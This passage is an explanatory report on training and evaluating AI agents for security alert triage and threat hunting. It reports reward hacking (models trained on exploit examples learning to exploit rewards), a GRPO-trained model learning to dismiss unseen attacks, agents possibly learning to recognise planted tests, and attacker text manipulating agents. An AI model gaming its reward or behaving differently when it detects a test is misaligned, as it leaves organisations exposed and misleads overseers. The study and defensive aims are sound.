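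The examples a model learns from before reinforcement learning can also make it more likely to exploit its reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained language models with an exploitable reward. Most off-the-shelf models did not learn to exploit it and could still improve at the real task. After training on examples that included exploits, however, several learned to exploit the reward, and some abandoned correct solutions they had already learned. This suggests that an agent trained first on the records of analysts who closed tickets unread to meet a target could start reinforcement learning with the same habit.

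### When a proxy is good enough

Proxies have advantages. A confirmation is easy to count and arrives within minutes, whereas the harm from a missed intrusion may take months to appear, if anyone discovers it at all. Confirmations are also a much steadier signal. In 25 investigations of logins like the one in the example, the agent would find five intrusions on average, but it could easily find anywhere from two to eight. It could therefore easily estimate the value of such an investigation at 80 or 320 instead of the correct 200.

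An agent that counts confirmations also makes the right choice on many days. Confirming as many alerts as possible averts the greatest loss when the queue holds only malware alerts, or when the login has less than a 5% chance of being an intrusion. If a login with a 20% chance turns up on one day in twenty, the agent averts a loss of 2,000 over those twenty days, compared with 2,150 for one that investigates the login when it appears. It misses only 7% of the possible benefit. If such logins turned up every other day, it would miss 43%.

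Experiments with imperfect rewards also give mixed results. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxy rewards for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

A sensible compromise is to use each proxy only where leads are alike. For example, a team could reward confirmations within the malware queue and let people decide how many hours go to unusual leads. Work on those unusual leads would still need a separate reward, or the agent would learn nothing useful from it.

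Chismon says SOC managers may privately track ticket counts to check the health of the service, provided they don't report them to their superiors or, arguably, even to their analysts. A trainer can similarly record the number of confirmations without including it in the reward. If the proxy has to be in the reward, the trainer can regularly test the agent on simulated intrusions and compare its score there with its proxy score. Skalse and colleagues describe a common pattern in which both scores rise at first, then the true score collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A trainer who sees this divergence can stop training and go back to an earlier version of the agent.

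## An experiment in which training led a model to dismiss attacks

Ticket counts and closing times make poor rewards partly because an agent can score well on them with wrong verdicts. Jérémy Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026), which studies alert triage rather than threat hunting, avoided that flaw by using a program to compare each verdict with the correct one. In all six runs that kept some attack types out of training, the model still learned to dismiss more attacks of those types. In one run that included every type, it learned to dismiss fewer attacks.

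### A simulated company and a budget of ten false positives

Canale built a simulator based on what Google has published about its own infrastructure. It models a company with 200 people, 343 laptops and workstations, and 166 servers, which produce about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources. The simulator adds 26 types of attack, such as an account that appears in two distant cities within 40 minutes, or a service that reads whole tables of user data. It also adds harmless activity that resembles an attack, including nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during a real outage.

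Canale wrote 16 of the attack types before tuning the detection rules and the other ten afterwards. Those ten, the held-out attack types, test how well the system handles new attacks.

The main measure of detection is recall within a budget of ten false positives a day. To calculate it, Canale sorts a method's alerts from the highest score to the lowest, goes down the list until the false positives would exceed ten a day, and counts the share of attacks found by then. The budget changes the ranking of methods completely:

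| Detection method | Recall, all alerts | False positives a day | Recall within ten a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known attack patterns | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Unusual behaviour | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Tuned rules | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Combined signals | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Combined signals, tuned rules, linked accounts and machines | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The methods in the last two rows keep a risk score r for each account, machine or service, and raise it with every suspicious signal:

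r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), where w = s ÷ (1 + f ÷ 10)

Here s is the signal's score and f is how many times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.9 has a weight w of 0.75 if its rule fires twice a day, but only 0.09 if it fires 90 times a day. The method in the last row also passes 40% of a signal's weight to linked accounts and machines, which helps when an attack leaves a little evidence in several places.

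The budget figures slightly overstate performance, because finding the threshold requires the true labels. When Canale fixed the threshold on three simulated worlds and applied it to seven others, the last method still found 71% of attacks, but it exceeded ten false positives a day in three of the seven. Growth is a bigger problem, since another of the better methods fell from 62% recall within the budget to 32% when the number of people and the traffic both increased tenfold.

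### Closed alerts and lost attacks

A language model can then read the alerts and close the harmless ones. Closing an alert that belongs to a real attack is a wrongful closure. The attack is lost only if the model closes every alert the attack triggered, since an analyst might still find it through one left open.

In one two-day simulation, the detectors found 39 of 73 attacks and raised 32.7 false positives a day. Google's Gemini 4, with no extra training, reduced the false positives to 3.3 a day but missed 12 of the 39 attacks. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would look better to a team that counted only false positives, because it reduced them to 2.7 a day, but it missed 17 of the 39 attacks.

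### The reward and its break-even point

Canale then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a version of the small model used in *I2C-GRPO*, on 1,208 alerts from ten simulated worlds. Attack events appeared in 57% of the alerts. The first stage was one supervised pass through the data, in which the model learned to reproduce the correct verdict and the identifiers of the attack's events. The second stage used GRPO, with eight sampled answers to each of 320 prompts.

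Each answer contains a verdict, a stated confidence and a list of the events that support it. The verdict earns:

| Verdict | Real attack | Harmless alert |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | 0.5 | 0 |
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | 1 |

The answer also gains 0.5 times the fraction of its cited events that belong to the attack, and loses the fraction that do not appear in the evidence. For example, if it cites four events, including two from the attack and one that is invented, it gains 0.25 and loses 0.25.

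Let p be the chance that an alert is a real attack. Leaving the citations aside, the expected rewards are:

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

review: 0.5p

Closing and asking for a review have the same expected reward when p = 0.4, so closing is better than review whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%. At 30%, the expected reward is 0.4 for closing and only 0.15 for review. A "malicious" verdict has an expected reward of 1.5p − 0.5, which exceeds both when the chance of an attack is above 50%, so asking for a review is the best choice only between 40% and 50%.

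The 40% threshold is high because the reward penalizes the two mistakes similarly. Closing an attack instead of sending it to review loses 1.5 points, while an unnecessary review forgoes 1 point. Few security teams would accept that ratio, and it would be especially risky at a working SOC where 0.01% of alerts belong to true attacks. An alert there would reach the threshold only if its evidence were about 6,700 times as likely to come from an attack as from harmless activity.

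The obvious correction is to increase the penalty for closing an attack. If the penalty is 5 points instead of 1, the expected reward for closing becomes (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p. This equals the alternative's expected reward of 0.5p when p is 1 ÷ 6.5, so closing should then have the higher expected reward only when p is below about 15%.

### Better with every type in training, worse on new types

Canale first trained the model on all the attack types that appeared in the alerts, then tested it on 345 alerts from three other simulated worlds. Before any training, the model closed 84.4% of the 186 attack alerts. Supervised training cut this to 26.9%, and GRPO cut it to 15.6%. GRPO prevented another 21 or so wrongful closures and let through only two more of the 159 harmless alerts. Flash-Lite closed 45.2% of the same attack alerts. This is a good result for GRPO, but it comes from a single training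 run.

The next experiment left the ten later attack types out of training. Only four of them raised alerts that reached the model, so the held-out results cover only those four: emergency access without an incident, software changes without a review, machines that start up with unexpected software, and misuse of a saved AI model. Together they account for 83 alerts. The table shows the share of alerts each version closed. The last column shows how many of the 320 prompts GRPO could learn from.

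| Training | Familiar attacks closed | Held-out attacks closed | Harmless alerts closed | Useful prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised, one epoch | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% | n/a |
| Supervised, two epochs | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% | n/a |
| GRPO, run 1 | 33.5% | 85.5% | 98.7% | 18 |
| GRPO, run 2 | 14.1% | 56.6% | 95.0% | 31 |
| GRPO, run 3 | 17.1% | 67.5% | 94.3% | 23 |
| GRPO, penalty for drifting from the starting model | 17.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 28 |
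| GRPO, run 2 with five-fold penalty | 13.5% | 43.4% | 96.2% | 39 |
| GRPO, run 3 with five-fold penalty | 17.6% | 69.9% | 96.2% | 23 |

All six GRPO runs started from the one-epoch model, and all six closed more familiar attacks, held-out attacks and harmless alerts than that model did. Run 2, one of the milder cases, closed about nine more harmless alerts than its starting model, but also 23 more attack alerts. After a second supervised epoch, the model wrongly closed fewer familiar and held-out attacks than after the first, and closed almost the same share of harmless alerts.

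The agreement between the six runs is fairly strong evidence about this model and reward, but weaker evidence about GRPO in general, because the runs share one starting model and one set of test alerts. Of the 83 held-out alerts, 56 concern a single attack type, emergency access without an incident. The one-epoch model closed 25 of those 56 and the two-epoch model closed 10, while GRPO with the ordinary penalty closed between 41 and 55. This attack is hard to tell from an engineer's legitimate use of emergency access, so the effect might have been smaller with other held-out attack types.

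The second supervised epoch did well, but Canale trained only one such model and did not try GRPO on top of it. Its success runs against what *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes as the prevailing view, that supervised training memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Supervised training generalised about as well as reinforcement learning once both used the same total number of sampled answers. Canale's second epoch only repeated the same alerts, so their finding doesn't explain the result, but it makes a supervised win less surprising.

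### Why the larger penalty did so little

The five-fold penalty should have lowered the break-even point from 40% to 15%. With the penalty, held-out closures fell from 56.6% to 43.4% in one pair of runs and rose from 67.5% to 69.9% in the other. Canale attributes part of this to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

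Take one attack alert with eight sampled answers, four of which close it and four of which ask for a review, and leave the citation terms aside:

| Penalty for closing an attack | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of closing | Advantage of review |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | four of −1, four of 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | four of −5, four of 0.5 | −2.25 | 2.75 | −1 | 1 |

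The larger penalty increases the standard deviation and the gap between the rewards by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation, which makes the advantages about 0.94 in size with either penalty.) The same is true of an uneven split, in that the larger penalty leaves the advantages unchanged as long as the group contains only closures and reviews.

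For a harmless alert with the same four-four split, closing has an advantage of 1 and review an advantage of −1, so the alert pushes the model towards closing exactly as hard as an attack pushes it away. Among alerts that look alike to the model, training will therefore favour closing whenever fewer than half are attacks. The effective break-even point in such groups is 50%, whether the designer intended 40% or 15%.

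When a group has three different rewards, the size of the penalty can change the advantage, but only slightly. If one of the four reviews becomes a "malicious" verdict, the advantage of closing is −0.98 with the ordinary penalty and −1.00 with the larger one. The improvement in one pair of runs could therefore easily be chance.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar cancellation in agents that earn a small bonus for predicting what they will observe next. When the bonus is the main difference between the answers in a group, changing its size has almost no effect on the advantages.

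Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would preserve the penalty's size. In the four-four example, the advantage of closing would be −0.75 with the ordinary penalty and −2.75 with the larger one. Canale did not test this, and it may cause other problems. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. The model produced the right format 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 0% of the time without the division.

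### What remains a hypothesis

Canale hypothesizes that GRPO taught the model to follow the reward's incentive to close alerts when p is below the 40% threshold, and that the model's estimate of p is lowest for attacks of unseen types. Testing this would require knowing the model's estimates, but every trained version states a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because the supervised examples all contained that number.

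Overconfidence is another possible explanation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain outcomes, and that removing it largely fixes the bias. An overconfident triage model might close an alert that it should have sent to review. Canale also suggests that GRPO may pull the closure rate towards a certain level, whether it starts above or below it. The model trained on all types started at 26.9% and fell to 15.6%, while the other model started at 10.6% on familiar attacks and rose to between 14% and 34%. These changes fit that explanation, but the first result comes from one run, and the two experiments differ in their training data and test alerts.

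The small number of useful prompts makes all these explanations harder to judge. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups had any differences in reward. After supervised training the model was so settled that its eight answers usually earned the same reward. If a model chooses between two verdicts and picks one of them with probability q, all eight answers agree with probability:

q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

At q = 0.99 this is about 92%, close to the 88% to 94% of groups from which the model learned nothing in this experiment. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calculates a share of only 44% for groups of eight on a large set of mathematics problems. Because so few groups were useful in Canale's runs, the model learned from at most 312 answers in each, all to alerts that it still answered inconsistently. A few unusual alerts could have had a large influence, which may be why the runs'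 results differed so much.

### Letting a fixed policy decide first

Canale's remedy is to limit what the model may close, using a fixed policy written in advance:

1. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts.
2. So does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more, without a call to the model.
3. The model reads the remaining alerts, and can close one only with a "benign" verdict and a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

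Canale combined this policy with the best detection method, which links accounts and machines, and ran the whole system on three two-day simulations. The detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of those, 102 reached analysts regardless of what the model decided, so the model could dismiss only the other 25.

| Model | Recall | False positives a day | Attacks lost, out of 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No model | 60.7% | 17.8 | 0 |
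| Gemini 4 | 60.7% | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 11.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised, one epoch | 53.5% | 2.2 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised and GRPO | 58.8% | 7.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised, two epochs | 60.7% | 10.2 | 0 |

GRPO helped here, as the model lost 4 attacks, compared with 15 for the one-epoch supervised model it started from. This is consistent with the held-out experiment, because these two versions appear to be the ones trained on all attack types, where GRPO had also reduced wrongful closures. The two-epoch model lost no attacks even though it had not been trained on the ten later types, but it let through more false positives than Gemini 4 or the GRPO model. The version that let through the fewest false positives lost by far the most attacks.

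The fixed policy explains only part of the result. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open, because the detection method had spread the evidence over several accounts and machines. When Canale replayed the same answers without the policy, recall fell from 60.7% to 58.7% for Gemini 4 and from 58.8% to 58.3% for the GRPO model. The policy's confidence requirement could never stop the Qwen models, because they always state exactly the required 0.9.

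Changing the detectors mattered much more. In one of the three simulations, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when its alerts came from the simpler method of combining signals and 67% when they came from the full system, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases. A team with limited time should probably improve the alerts before it trains a model to judge them.

The models can still lose attacks under this policy. On three new simulations, generated after Canale had settled the design, Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 23 attacks left to it. Attackers could also write deceptive text that persuades the models to close alerts. The fixed safeguards reduced this risk but did not remove it.

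Most attacks of new types raised no alert, so they never reached the model, and no change to the triage reward could have helped detect them. In the first three simulations, the full system detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 14 of 81 attacks (17%) of the ten later types.

### Near failure on real logs

The simulator makes detection easier than it would be in a real company. It records every layer of the network, and its tables show who owns each device. Attacks are also very common, at about 49 a day for a company of 200 people in the two-day simulations. Canale trained and tested the Qwen model only on alerts from this simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would dismiss attacks in a real company.

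The detection methods performed poorly on real records. One test used 58 days of logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a total of 1.05 billion events, including 169 attack cases staged by a testing team. Even when allowed 100 false positives a day, the methods produced only one alert that caught the testers' activity, and its evidence covered 19 of the cases. On records from a computer in a US defence research exercise, one method detected all three labelled attacks, but with 109 false positives a day, and no method detected any of them when limited to ten a day.

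Canale's explanation is that the methods have nothing to combine because the login data come from a single source. This is plausible, since the methods were built to combine sources, but many real organisations also have gaps in their logs.

The study has one author and tests GRPO on only one small model. The code, prompts and result files are public, so others can repeat the experiment fairly easily. The most useful repetition would keep the same alerts and starting model, remove the division by the standard deviation, and train again with each of the two penalties. If the larger penalty then reduced wrongful closures on held-out types, the division would be a likely cause of the mixed results. If it didn't, the explanation based on the reward's incentive would look much weaker.

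## Workload limits, audits and planted attacks

The fixed policy in Canale's system limits which alerts the model may close, whatever the model has learned. A designer can also build a limit into the training. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises one quantity while keeping another under a cap:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return of policy π. C(π) is its expected cost, such as the number of alerts it sends to analysts each day, and d is the cap on that cost. Researchers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

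### A price that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the cap into a price, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ[C(π) − d]

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The agent looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible, and after each round of training the algorithm corrects the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[C(π) − d])

The penalty weight rises while the policy is over the cap and falls while it is under, but never below zero. The step size η sets how fast the weight changes.

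Suppose a day's queue holds 280 alerts and the analysts can handle 80. Escalating averts an expected loss of 10 for each of 20 alerts, 4 for each of another 60, and 1 for each of the remaining 200. With λ at 0, the agent escalates all 280, which is 200 too many. If η is 0.01, λ rises to 0.01 × 200 = 2. The expected loss averted by escalating each of the 200 lowest-value alerts is now less than λ, so the agent escalates only the other 80 and λ stops changing.

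A weighted penalty works the same way, except that the designer fixes λ in advance. A penalty of 2 would give the same policy, but 0.5 would send all 280 alerts to the analysts and 5 would send only 20. The right penalty also depends on the queue. If a new detection rule triples every group, a penalty of 2 sends 240 alerts, three times what the analysts can handle. Under a cap, λ would rise to about 4, where escalating any of the 180 alerts in the middle group makes no difference to the agent's penalized reward. The best policy then escalates the 60 most valuable alerts and a random ninth of the middle group.

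The cap holds only on average, though. With the same step size, λ would keep crossing 4 without settling. The agent would escalate 60 alerts in each of eight rounds, then 240 in the ninth. That averages 80, but the analysts couldn't get through 240 in one round. A team with a strict daily limit should therefore also enforce it outside the learned policy, such as by sending analysts only the 80 highest-scoring alerts.

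A penalty is a better choice than a cap when analysts can work extra hours. On a day with 500 strong leads, a cap of 80 forces the agent to drop 420 of them, while a penalty equal to the real cost of an investigation allows it to pursue all 500. The multiplier λ can help a manager decide how many extra hours to add. If λ settles at 4, one more investigation a day would avert an expected loss of about 4, which the manager can compare with the cost of an analyst's time.

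### A cap on wasted escalations

In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) applied a cap to alert triage at an Indonesian telecoms operator with more than 100 million subscribers. They trained on 559,792 events from 270 days and tested on 74,909 alerts from the next 90 days. Analysts had labelled every test alert, about half of them as threats.

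They treat triage as a contextual bandit, with a reward in three parts:

r = 0.6 × coverage + 0.2 × speed + 0.2 × false positives

The last term scores how well the policy avoids false positives. The weights are fixed, so training uses a weighted sum without a multiplier. The cap applies after training, when a controller chooses between the learned policy and two anomaly detectors. One detector, an isolation forest, flags alerts that are easy to separate from the rest. The other, an autoencoder, learns to reproduce harmless alerts and flags those it reproduces badly.

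The cap limits the share of escalated alerts that prove benign, which is 1 minus precision. The strict cap is 10%, and the looser caps are 30% and 50%. Among the models that meet the cap, the controller picks the one with the lowest such share.

The detectors use only seven features of each alert, and the 74,909 alerts have 503 distinct combinations of them. Ghifiardi and Rachman therefore grouped alerts with identical features into clusters and ranked the clusters instead of single alerts. In each method's top 32 clusters, the share of benign alerts was 0% for the learned policy, 0.7% for the autoencoder and 4.1% for the isolation forest. The learned policy stayed at 0% for almost 300 clusters, or about 11,000 alerts.

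The learned policy ranked single alerts no better than chance. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen threat above a randomly chosen benign alert, was 0.488, compared with 0.5 for guessing and about 0.71 for each detector. Of its 1,000 highest-ranked single alerts, 58.3% were benign.

Ghifiardi and Rachman attribute the poor AUC to the reward, which did not train the policy to reproduce the verdicts, and they consider clusters the valid unit because so many alerts tie. But their own analyst study undermines the perfect score. It used 3,027 alerts from the policy's top 32 clusters, and only 43.3% were threats. If those clusters contained no benign alerts, the figure would be 100%. The 0% therefore deserves little weight until somebody explains the discrepancy.

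The verdicts raise another problem. One field that the operator's SIEM already attaches to each alert, its classification, had an AUC of 0.995 against the analysts' verdicts. Sorting by that field alone would beat all three models. Either the product is extremely good or the analysts mostly follow its label, and in the second case agreement with the analysts is largely agreement with the product. Ghifiardi and Rachman confirmed that a fixed rule produces the field, but they warn that earlier verdicts may have shaped the product's classifications. (A simple regression that used this field and six others reached only 0.798, although it could have copied the field, so one of these figures may be wrong.)

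Even with perfect data, this cap would be a poor safeguard because it ignores missed attacks. The isolation forest's results show how easily a method can satisfy it:

| Alerts escalated | Benign share | Threats found |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 10,487 | 4.1% | 25.7% |

All three rows meet the strict cap, and the row with the lowest benign share misses 99.9% of the threats. The learned policy's 11,000 alerts could contain at most 30% of the threats, even if all the alerts were real. The cap doesn't limit the analysts' workload either, since an agent could escalate a million alerts and still meet the cap if 900,000 of them were threats.

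A better design would maximise the number of attacks found within a cap on analysts' hours. Ghifiardi and Rachman move towards this by advising that more alerts be escalated where a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted investigation.

### Fewer false alarms when attacks are rare

Half of the telecoms operator's alerts were threats, which makes a low benign share fairly easy to reach. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) studies alert triage on two public datasets where fewer than 1% of events are malicious. Its method monitors a conventional classifier's scores for shifts and does not use reinforcement learning. After a shift, an analyst labels a small batch of events, half close to the decision threshold and half with the highest scores. PACT updates the classifier once it has at least 32 labels.

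On the first dataset, PACT reduced false alarms by 43%, but average recall over the periods with attacks fell from 82% to 72%. The second dataset, BOTS v1, comes from a security competition run by the software company Splunk. These are its results:

| Method | False alarms per million harmless events | Average recall | Attack events missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original classifier, stricter threshold | 28 | 33.7% | 22,273 |
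| PACT | 21,271 | 89.1% | 3,280 |
| Original classifier | 27,023 | 89.1% | 3,280 |
| Updates at fixed intervals, random labels | 316,540 | 100% | 0 |
| Updates after score shifts, random labels | 999,455 | 100% | 0 |

Minimising false positives alone would favour the first row. Maximising recall alone would allow the last, where the classifier flags practically everything.

PACT's 21% reduction in false alarms is useful and took only 382 labels. But investigating 21,271 false alarms at ten minutes each would take about 3,500 hours. A team that could handle only 100 false alarms per million events would have to use the stricter threshold or one slightly less strict. PACT left recall unchanged on this dataset because the attack lasted 47 minutes and most of the updates happened outside that period. The experiment assumes that the analyst's labels are always right.

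### What a random audit can find

Nobody knows the true recall on a live network, but a team can reopen some of the leads its agent closed to estimate how many attacks the agent has dismissed.

Suppose the agent has closed 10,000 leads and 20 of them were attacks. Each attack has a 1% chance of being in a random sample of 100, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Most such audits would find nothing, and the team might wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. Even if nearly 300 of the closed leads were attacks, an audit of 100 leads would still find none of them about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 attacks, the team would have to reopen about 1,400 leads, which would take more than 230 hours at ten minutes each.

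This assumes that the auditor recognises every attack. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's study, three analysts reviewed the same 2,000 alerts, which no model had ranked. They found 99.9%, 25.1% and 4.8% of the threats, and their agreement was no better than chance. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes, which left little more than a second per alert, so the analysts probably investigated almost none of them. An audit at that pace would be of little use. If the auditor recognises a quarter of attacks, the chance of finding one in a sample of 100 falls from 18% to about 5%.

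A stratified audit divides the leads into groups and samples the riskier ones more heavily. Suppose 1,000 of the closed leads involve administrators' accounts or important servers, and the team reopens 80 of these and 20 of the other 9,000. The chance of catching at least one attack depends on where the 20 attacks are:

| Attacks among the 1,000 riskier leads | Attacks among the other 9,000 | Chance of catching at least one |
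|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 5 | 72% |
| 2 | 18 | 19% |
| 0 | 20 | 4% |

If the team has judged the risk well, the same 100 reviews are four times as likely to reveal a problem. If the attacks are spread evenly, the team loses nothing. It does badly only when attacks are concentrated among the leads it considered safe, where an intruder who knew the audit plan would try to hide. So the team should always keep some reviews for the low-risk group and change the groups from time to time.

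To estimate the total number of missed attacks, the team must weight each attack it finds by the number of closed leads it represents, which is 12.5 in the riskier sample and 450 in the lower-risk sample. A single attack found in the lower-risk sample can therefore change the estimate greatly. The audit also supplies verdicts on leads that the agent would never have opened, which reduces the selective labels problem.

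### Planting attacks

A team can plant attacks itself instead of searching for rare missed ones. Testers carry out a harmless version of an attack on the live network, or insert recorded traces of one into the logs, and then check whether the agent reports it. If they plant 20 attacks and the agent finds 16, its measured recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. Twenty planted attacks usually give a better estimate of recall than 100 random reviews. An attack carried out on the network also tests whether the necessary logs reach the agent.

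The result applies only to the kinds of attack the team planted, so some should be types held out of training, as in Canale's experiment. It also applies only to the logs that were available. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports and built 370 investigations with different sets of logs. When agents had only the logs from individual machines, the share of attacker actions they covered fell by 1.6 percentage points. But for 35.5% of the actions they had covered before, they no longer cited enough evidence, although the evidence was still available. The overall score barely reflects this change, so a team should record which planted attacks the agent finds as well as how many.

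An agent may also learn to recognise the test. Testers tend to reuse the same accounts, machines, tools and working hours, and a planted account may have no history before the attack. Suppose the agent trains on 60 attacks, and a team planted 50 of them using the same test account. An agent that reports only activity by that account would find 83% of the attacks and none of the real intruders. It could learn to do this without any concept of a test, because the account name would predict the reward.

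There is some evidence that artificial details change how agents behave. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) uses a simulated incident to test agents that respond to attacks. During development, models were less likely to act when the logs and emails lacked realistic information about their origin. This observation was informal, but it suggests that a crude test can misjudge an agent even if the agent has never trained on it.

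Testers can vary the accounts, machines and times they use for planted attacks, and give the planted accounts a normal history. They can also train a simple classifier to spot the planted attacks from those details alone. If it succeeds, the agent could learn to do the same. The safest precaution is to keep a separate set of planted attacks that never affects the reward. If an agent finds 95% of the attacks used in training but only 50% of the separate set, it has probably learned to recognize patterns in how the testers plant attacks.

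### Hunting without alerts

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests threat hunting with recorded attacks. It uses 106 attack procedures that cover 86 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. A simulator combines the procedures into campaigns, shifts the times and renames accounts and machines, which makes the recordings harder to recognise. The agent receives a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and no alerts. It searches the database with queries and must submit the exact time of each malicious event.

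The researchers tested five models on 26 campaigns. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events, and no model found all of them in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every ATT&CK tactic (a type of attacker goal, such as stealing passwords). Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models did not reach it for any.

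Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, also ran a larger test with 11 models. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes more than 880 runs, each limited to 50 queries. Claude Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the malicious events at an average cost of $17.98 per run, while Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% for $0.19. Some models treated the task as finished and stopped before using all their queries.

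The news report *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* (Williams, 2026) gives a much higher figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which it says detected an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic. Both figures can be right if some tactics produce far more events than others. For example, an agent that finds 9 of 10 events for one tactic and 20 of 1,000 for another has an average recall of 46% per tactic but has found only 2.9% of all events. The higher figure may be more relevant to a hunter, since a few events can be enough to expose an intruder. An agent that identifies the stolen account but lists only 5 of its 500 malicious events would score 1% on the stricter measure.

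The benchmark's correct answers come from Sigma rules, the same kind of detection rules that *Sigma-Hunter* trains models to write. A malicious event that no rule matches presumably doesn't count, and a program that ran the rules would find nearly every event that does. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can rediscover what existing rules detect, while hunting is most valuable for finding what they miss. This would matter even more if the benchmark, which runs as a reinforcement-learning environment, were used for training, because an agent rewarded for these answers would learn to imitate the rules.

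Simbian also has a commercial interest in the result. Its chief executive told Williams that the company's system, which adds other software around language models, reaches 95% accuracy at customers' sites. That figure comes from different data and can't be compared with the benchmark scores.

The tested models are also old by now. According to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*, the larger test included Claude Opus 4.7, but the older 4.6 did best. There seem to be no published results for the much stronger models released since, so 3.8% does not establish the current limit.

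### What a larger budget buys

Newer models have done very well on an easier task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used the BOTS v1 data, on which PACT was also tested, but asked agents 31 questions about two known incidents. For 23 of the questions, the agents also received answers to earlier ones. Because the investigation was guided, the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would do at open hunting.

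The researchers limited spending to $2.10 per attempt and counted any attempt that went over as a failure. They also asked some models the same questions without tools or earlier answers.

| Model | Score with tools | Tool calls in the whole run | Score from the question alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 603 | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 1,357 | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 309 | 14.6% |
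| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 1,481 | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | 4,450 | not reported |

Three of the models could earn at least half of the points without reading any logs. The dataset has been public since 2017, so their training data probably included answers to it. This recognition problem is a good reason not to build planted attacks from well-known recordings. Claude Fable 5's score is more convincing evidence of skill, because the model could answer few of the questions without the logs.

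When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit to $4.20, it made 488 more tool calls, but its score rose by only 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. More spending did help on a set of hacking challenges, where the same model solved 76.1% within $0.80 and 86.4% within $2.10. Kassianik and colleagues think that in investigations, the extra money often goes to more searches after the agent has already missed the key piece of evidence.

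This suggests that a fairly tight cap on queries might reduce performance only slightly on guided questions. The same cap may not suit a hunt, where the agent has to find its own starting point. The agents also didn't know their spending limit, so they couldn't plan around it as a policy trained under a cap might. The reported costs leave out the time analysts spend checking the answers, which may well be the larger expense.

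### Acting before checking

An agent with permission to act can create a different kind of work. In *OpenSec*, the agent can isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts while a simulated attacker moves from a phishing email towards stealing data. Each episode lasts up to 15 steps. Some of the evidence contains text the attacker wrote to manipulate the agent.

Barnes measures how often the agent fetches trusted evidence about a target before acting against it. He tested four models on 40 episodes each:

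| Model | Average reward | Episodes with a wrong containment | Actions preceded by evidence | First action, average step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 65.0% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 45.0% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

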